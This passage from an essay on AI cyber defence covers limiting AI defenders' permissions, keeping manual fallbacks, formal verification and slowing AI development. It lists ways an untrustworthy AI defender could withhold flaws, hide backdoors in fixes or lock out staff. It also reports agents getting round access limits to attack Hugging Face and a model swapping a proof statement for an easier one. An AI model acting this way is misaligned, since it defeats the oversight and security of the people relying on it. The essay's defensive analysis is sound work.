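| Finding flaws in a copy of a program | The source code | Keep a flaw secret | Test the flaws it reports, and have others search the same code |
| Drafting a fix | The source code and a place to test it | Hide a new flaw in the fix | Review and test the fix before installing it |
| Flagging suspicious activity | Live records of network traffic | Ignore a particular intruder | Stage attacks without telling the AI |
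| Isolating one machine for ten minutes | Permission for that action only | Cause repeated short outages | Keep a record that the AI cannot alter |
| Defending a whole network | Administrator rights everywhere | Lock out the staff or let attackers in | Mostly after the event |

A defender with limited access usually prevents less harm, but limiting its access can still be worthwhile. In the invented example used earlier, the defender prevents 10 units of harm a year, but a 2% annual chance of a failure that does 500 units of harm cancels out that benefit. Suppose a narrower defender prevents only 6 units a year, but its limited access keeps the harm from a failure to 50. At the same 2% chance of failure, the expected harm is 1 unit a year, which leaves a net benefit of 5 units a year.

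Checking a model's work also has limits. People can confirm every flaw that a model reports without learning that it withheld one. A second model may not help if it makes the same mistakes, and a reviewer may miss a backdoor in a long, complicated fix. These problems are much smaller than the danger of an untrustworthy AI with administrator rights, but they are a reason to keep some human experts who search the same code themselves.

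The Hugging Face case is a harder problem for this reply. OpenAI had also tried to limit what its agents could do, and they got round the limits through a service it had left connected so that they could install software. A written policy restricts an AI only if technical controls enforce it, and the AI may be very good at finding gaps in them. Stix and colleagues also expect the limits to loosen over time, because a more capable AI is more useful with broader permissions, and because future systems may persuade people to grant them.

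Refusing AI help would not remove the danger, though. OpenAI expects that many other models, including open-source ones, will soon match the abilities of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Criminals could then use similar agents to attack a hospital, whether or not it had an AI defender. A hospital that refused even to let AI search its software for flaws would give up some of the safest help available and leave more flaws for attackers to find.

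Attacks that move too fast for human review are still the hardest case. People can set the AI's limits in advance and make its actions expire automatically. If the AI wrongly isolates a hospital's scanner from the network with a ten-minute expiry, staff will be inconvenienced, but the scanner will reconnect when the time runs out, even if the AI doesn't release it.

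## Keeping the ability to manage without AI

An organisation can use an AI defender every day without depending on it, as long as enough of its protection works with the AI switched off and people can take over the rest. Much of the protection that works without AI is ordinary maintenance, and some of it involves no software.

### Patches and separate networks

An installed patch keeps protecting a system even if the AI that found the flaw later fails or is withdrawn. Patching mostly requires staff time and downtime. It does not help with flaws that no defender has found, or with old equipment whose maker no longer supplies updates. Murray expects organisations to cope best with AI attackers if they already know what they must protect, which systems are exposed and how well their defences work.

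Separating networks protects systems that nobody can patch quickly. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) recommends that operators of essential services be able to cut their vital systems off from the internet and all other networks for three months while critical services continue, and to rebuild those systems quickly. Most of these systems are operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and circuit breakers. An operator first works out which systems each service needs, then finds where it can disconnect them. A later guide, also called *CI Fortify* (2026), gives the steps.

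The US cyber security agency, CISA, started an initiative with the same name in May 2026. CISA tells operators to prepare to work in isolation "for weeks to months", according to Cybersecurity Dive. TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation* reports that they should assume phone networks, the internet and suppliers may be unreliable, and that intruders may already have some access to their operational technology.

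Disconnecting a network stops fast attackers as well as slow ones, but only if they are not already inside it. Duncan Greatwood, who runs Xage Security, raises this objection in Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*. He says operators also need controls inside the network, because attackers have often entered through a supplier or with a stolen password long before the crisis.

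Isolation also cuts off any AI defender that runs on its supplier's computers. A power company that plans to work alone for three months will therefore have to do without hosted AI for that time. Unless it keeps an open-weight model on its own machines, its people and fixed rules have to be good enough to defend it.

### Software with a proof

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property, in a form that another program can check. The proof covers all possible inputs, while a test tries only some of them.

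Buterin (2026), in *Vitalik*, an essay on the future of Ethereum, explains the method with the Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the previous two: 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21, 34. The claim to be proved is that every third number is even and the others are odd. The first three are odd, odd and even. If any block of three follows this pattern, the next three numbers are odd + even, which is odd, even + odd, which is odd, and odd + odd, which is even. The next block therefore follows the pattern too, and so does every later one.

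The same reasoning can protect an account. In Vulnerability-Lookup, an attacker could reuse an old link to reset somebody's password. Suppose the repaired program keeps a list of used links, refuses any link on the list and adds each link it accepts. At the start, no link has worked twice. If that is true before a request, it is still true afterwards, because the program refuses a used link and records a new one. So no link ever works twice, even for requests no tester thought of.

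This proof holds only if the program handles one request at a time. If two requests with the same link arrive together, the program might check the list for both before recording either, and both would succeed. The proof also doesn't cover a thief who takes an unused link from somebody's email. Most disappointments with formal verification come from a hidden assumption, like the one about requests, or an omitted property, like protection against theft.

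Researchers have been able to check proofs by machine for almost 60 years, but few programmers use the method because the proofs are so tedious to write. Buterin argues that AI changes this because a model can write very fast code that is hard for people to read, then prove that it always gives the same results as a slower, readable version. Nobody has to supervise the model for the hours this takes, because an ordinary program with fixed rules checks the proof and rejects it if any step is faulty. Users can check the proof once and run the program from then on.

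Using AI once to build something checkable creates much less dependence than relying on it continuously. Suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time. If it defends a network against 20 separate attacks, it has about a 12% chance of stopping them all. If it writes a proof that a program is safe, it can try again until a proof checker accepts one. This takes 1.1 attempts on average, and a failed attempt wastes only computing time. The program would also remain just as safe if the model became unavailable the next day.

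The AI doesn't have to be trustworthy, provided that somebody reads the statement it proved. Somebody has to read it because an AI can change it. A model called Leanstral once replaced the statement Buterin had given it with an easier one. Reading the statement can also be hard. Yoichi Hirai, an Ethereum developer, asks how anyone can know that a proved statement matches reality. *Your guide to formal verification when machines write Lean proofs* (Hirai, 2026) recommends starting with programming languages whose descriptions fit in a few pages.

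There is good evidence that formal verification works on the parts of a program that people verify. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested compilers, which translate source code into instructions for a processor, by feeding them random programs. The bugs they found in CompCert, a formally verified compiler, were in parts that the proof did not cover. For example, CompCert could produce a number too large for its slot in an instruction, because its developers had assumed that another program would catch this. After the developers fixed the bugs, testing that used about six years of processor time found no further program that CompCert translated wrongly, a better result than that of any other compiler in the test.

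In 2015 DARPA gave hackers six weeks to take over an unmanned helicopter, starting with access to one part of its computer system. They failed to reach the flight controls, which relied on verified software, but they did not have the AI models of 2026.

Unverified parts of software still cause errors. In November 2025 a researcher reported that a partly verified cryptography library produced wrong keys and signatures on some processors. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) discusses a bug in a partly verified system for proving that a computation was done correctly. Proofs about code also don't stop an attacker from working out a secret key by measuring a chip's power use. One of Buterin's own examples, *evm.asm*, carries a warning not to use it for anything of value.

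Buterin therefore wants people to thoroughly verify only a small "secure core", such as the central part of an operating system. Other programs would run with minimal permissions and could fail without taking the core down. Formal verification suits a core like this when a description of what it must do is much simpler than the code that does it. The method works poorly for a hospital's booking system, because nobody can write down everything the staff expect of the system.

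Each change to the program also needs a new proof. If only AI can write that proof, the owner still partly depends on AI, but has weeks rather than milliseconds to find another model. Buterin runs Leanstral, an open-weight model, on his own laptop, so losing a supplier would slow this work but not end it.

### Clean air

Ventilation, air filters and germicidal lamps protect people from airborne disease even if every tool for screening DNA orders has failed. They work without identifying the germ, so an attacker gains nothing by redesigning it to look unfamiliar.

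In a standard model of airborne infection, a person's risk is 1 − e^(−*d*), where *d* is the dose of germs they breathe in, measured so that a dose of 1 infects about 63% of people. If *d* is 0.5, the risk is about 39%. Four times as much clean air cuts *d* to 0.125 and the risk to about 12%. Clean air helps most in rooms that people share for hours, and much less when an infected person coughs in someone's face.

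During the Covid-19 pandemic, Andrew Conway Morris and colleagues tested machines that combined filters and ultraviolet light at a hospital in Cambridge. They found the virus in one ward's air on all five sampling days before the machines ran, none of the five while they ran, and four of the five after they were switched off. The test was small and measured virus in the air, not infections. Cleaning the air does nothing against diseases that spread through food, water or touch, and it costs money every year because filters need replacing and fans use electricity.

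### A second supplier

A second supplier with a different underlying model protects a defender against losing the first, but less well against attacks that both models miss.

A backup contract with a second supplier may be useless in an emergency if the organisation has never used the product. The organisation could instead send the second supplier a tenth of its alerts throughout the year. Its staff would then know how to use the second product, and the permissions would already be set up. It could also send staged attacks to both products to measure how often they miss the same ones. It would have to pay for a second subscription and do the work of running two systems.

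Governments can also spread the risk across a region, which individual buyers have little reason to do. If four neighbouring hospitals each choose the best product, they will probably all choose the same one. A health service that buys for all of them could give two hospitals one model and two another. Each hospital would still pay for only one product, and if either model failed, two hospitals could go on accepting ambulances. But two hospitals would have the second-best product every day. And if both models were American, a single US order broader than that of June 2026 could withdraw them both.

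### Practising with the AI switched off

Manual fallback has worked in at least one serious attack. In December 2015 intruders took remote control of three Ukrainian electricity distributors' systems, opened their circuit breakers and cut off about 225,000 customers. Engineers drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours. They could do this because the breakers still had hand controls and the companies still employed people who knew how to use them. The distributors had lost control of their computers, not an AI defender, but the same lesson applies.

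CISA wants operators to practise replacing damaged systems and switching to manual work. The Five Eyes cyber security agencies say more generally that having security controls is not enough, and that leaders need to be confident the controls will work in a real incident. *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, says that operators will increasingly have to be able to keep essential services going while partly disconnected or compromised. Neglecting this could become expensive for operators if insurers and courts adopt that standard.

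A security team could work without its AI for one day a month. For six analysts, that is 72 analyst-days a year, or about a third of one full-time job. To keep the network protected, the team could leave the AI running but show its alerts only to a supervisor, who could end the exercise if a serious alert appeared. Comparing what the team caught with what the AI caught would also show how much protection the AI adds.

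Such exercises prepare people for attacks they can imagine. They help less when AI attackers have changed their methods since the last exercise, so somebody has to keep the staged attacks up to date. No organisation appears to have published results from regular exercises like these with an AI defender, so their value is still inferred from other kinds of work.

### Eighteen days without the AI

Suppose a hospital with 3,000 computers loses its AI defence system on a Friday evening and gets it back 18 days later. The figures are invented, but the preparations follow CISA advice that the American Hospital Association's *CISA announces initiative to bolster critical infrastructure against nation-state cyberattacks* (2026) passes on to hospitals.

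The AI normally screens 5,000 security events a day and sends the staff 20 alerts. Without it, fixed rules reduce the 5,000 events to 600, which analysts must check themselves. Six analysts can each check 50 a shift, and each works five days out of seven, so together they check an average of about 214 a day. That leaves 386 unchecked each day and almost 7,000 after 18 days, any of which could be a real threat.

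On the first evening, a prepared hospital disconnects everything it can spare. It closes the connections that suppliers use for remote maintenance, stops web browsing on the wards and takes online booking down. This inconveniences patients and staff, but with fewer ways in, the rules produce only 200 alerts a day, which six analysts can just about read.

| Part of the hospital | During the 18 days | What the hospital had to prepare |
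|---|---|---|
| Operating theatres, wards and scanners | Continue, without remote help from equipment makers | Separate networks, and technicians who can do basic repairs |
| Test results for family doctors | Continue more slowly, by phone and on paper | Printed forms and phone numbers |
| Online booking | Stops | Extra staff to answer the phones |
| Reading security alerts | Continues by hand | Fixed rules, and analysts who have practised |
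| Cutting off an infected computer at night | Takes about 20 minutes instead of seconds | Someone on call, with authority to act |
| Installing urgent updates | Continues, in an order that people choose | A list of the hospital's most important systems |

Small omissions can undo the plan. TechInformed notes that licences are a known problem for isolated operators. A laboratory program that has to contact its maker every 14 days would stop working four days before the AI came back, unless the hospital had arranged a licence that works offline. Hospitals also need to know what they are connected to. According to daily.dev's *CISA pushes critical infrastructure operators to prepare to work in isolation*, experts say most operators do not fully know what their operational technology depends on.

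Once the AI is available again, the hospital should restore its outside connections one at a time. If the hospital has stored its network records locally, the AI can first search the records from the 18 days it missed for signs of an intruder.

### The price and speed of an idle fallback

The hospital has to pay for fallback staff and equipment it hardly ever needs, so whether they are worth having depends on how often it loses the AI. Suppose the fallback costs $600,000 a year and reduces the cost of an 18-day loss of the AI from $10 million to $3 million. If such a loss happens once every ten years, the fallback saves an average of $700,000 a year and is just worth having. If it happens once every twenty years, the fallback saves only $350,000 a year, and the hospital would do better to spend the money on something else.

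Two considerations favour the fallback. First, past outages are a poor guide to future losses, because attackers may strike while the AI is unavailable or cause the outage themselves. Second, much of the preparation has other uses. CISA points out that an operator able to work in isolation is also better prepared for storms and broken components, so the hospital shouldn't count the entire $600,000 as the cost of protecting against the loss of its AI.

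Hospitals could also share a reserve of analysts. If ten hospitals shared ten analysts, they could send all ten analysts to whichever hospital lost its AI. This is cheap and works well for isolated failures, but if all ten hospitals used the same model and it failed, each would get only one analyst.

The objection about speed is harder to answer. An infection that doubled every minute would spread from one computer to all 3,000 in the hospital in about 12 minutes, before the person on call had done anything. The only good defence is to slow the attacker down beforehand. If the hospital has divided its network into 30 sealed sections of 100 computers, the infection fills one section in about seven minutes and stops there. The person on call still arrives too late to save that section, but the hospital can probably treat patients without it.

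Some services cannot slow an attacker down like this. A payment network that disconnects itself can no longer process payments, and a warship cannot delay an incoming missile. Their fallback has to be another automatic system, such as fixed rules or a second model, with people at most supervising it. For these services the objection is largely right, and their owners may have to accept some dependence on AI.

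### How much the AI may do alone

An organisation can also limit its dependence by limiting the AI's authority. Sharma and Pursiainen distinguish two arrangements that people often confuse. A person "on the loop" can interrupt the AI as it acts, while a person "in the loop" must approve an action before the AI can take it. People can also be "in command", setting goals and limits in advance. An organisation can use different arrangements for different tasks or switch between them in a crisis.

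Thapa and colleagues use "bounded deployment" to mean giving an AI narrow permissions, isolating it from other systems, keeping a way to undo its actions and requiring human approval for the important ones. The table applies these measures to the hospital.

| Level of authority | Example | Who decides | What the hospital loses if the AI is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Ranking tomorrow's updates | A technician | A better order for the work |
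| Reversible action | Isolating up to 20 office computers for ten minutes | The AI, and staff can cancel | A fast response at night |
| Disruptive action | Closing a section of 100 computers | The duty officer, or a rule agreed in advance | Little, if staff have practised |
| Irreversible action | Wiping a server | Two people, after checking the backup | Nothing, because the AI never had this power |

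The limit of 20 computers matters because many reversible actions can add up to a disaster. If the AI wrongly isolated every machine in the hospital for ten minutes, each one would be easy to reconnect, but a patient in intensive care might not survive the interruption. For the same reason, the AI may isolate office computers but not heart monitors.

The limit also weakens the defence. An infection that starts on one computer and doubles every minute reaches 32 computers in five minutes, more than the AI is allowed to isolate on its own. The hospital could write a rule in advance that lets the AI close the whole section in that case, and have a device outside the AI's control enforce the rule. The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, since Sharma and Pursiainen note that the oversight it requires includes, where relevant, built-in limits that the system cannot override.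 The NCSC's criteria could help the hospital decide which actions belong at which level.

### Slowing the threat down

Governments and developers could reduce the need for AI defence by slowing the development of AI that can attack. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone the start of the main training of its next flagship model from November to January. The delay will last at least six weeks, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller research projects continue. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay. Anthropic wanted stronger safeguards first, and it is moving dozens of engineers into safety and related work, with more than 100 other staff to follow.

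Amodei also wants federal laws requiring developers to assess risks before each new training run, submit to outside tests and give independent experts access inside the company. A regulator could ban the release of a model that was too dangerous. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human abilities.

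A six-week delay would hold back growth of only about 23% in the length of hacking task that models can handle, if that length doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated. A six-month delay would hold back growth of about 140%. Neither delay would stop attackers from using the models they already have.

The usual objection is that rivals will not slow down. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations writes that competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely even among American companies. Getting China to slow down would be harder, because American law does not apply there.

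ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* offers the best reply, which is that Chinese developers are fast partly because they have someone to follow. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power, which on past trends should put them about 13 months ahead, but their lead is only about six or seven months. Chinese developers seem to recover half of the 13 months through distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers), and they gain a little more by copying proven methods and buying training materials once these become cheap. If American companies held back new models for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from them. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down on its own and probably keep its lead.

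Estimates of how much distillation helps Chinese developers rest on scarce evidence, as ChinaTalk acknowledges, and those developers can also advance without following American ones. If they moved at half their usual speed with nobody to follow, a complete American halt of six weeks would shorten a seven-month lead by about three weeks, and a halt of 14 months would eliminate it. The reply therefore supports short pauses and delayed releases much better than a long halt.

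For defenders, the effect on criminals may matter more than which country leads. If Chinese developers had less to copy, their open-weight models would improve more slowly, and criminals would wait longer for better tools. Defenders would also wait longer, unless American companies gave vetted defenders new models before everyone else, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing.

A delay helps only organisations that use the extra time. Many of the IT service providers in ENISA's survey took over three months to apply critical patches, so a six-week delay would end before they had installed the fixes available when it began.
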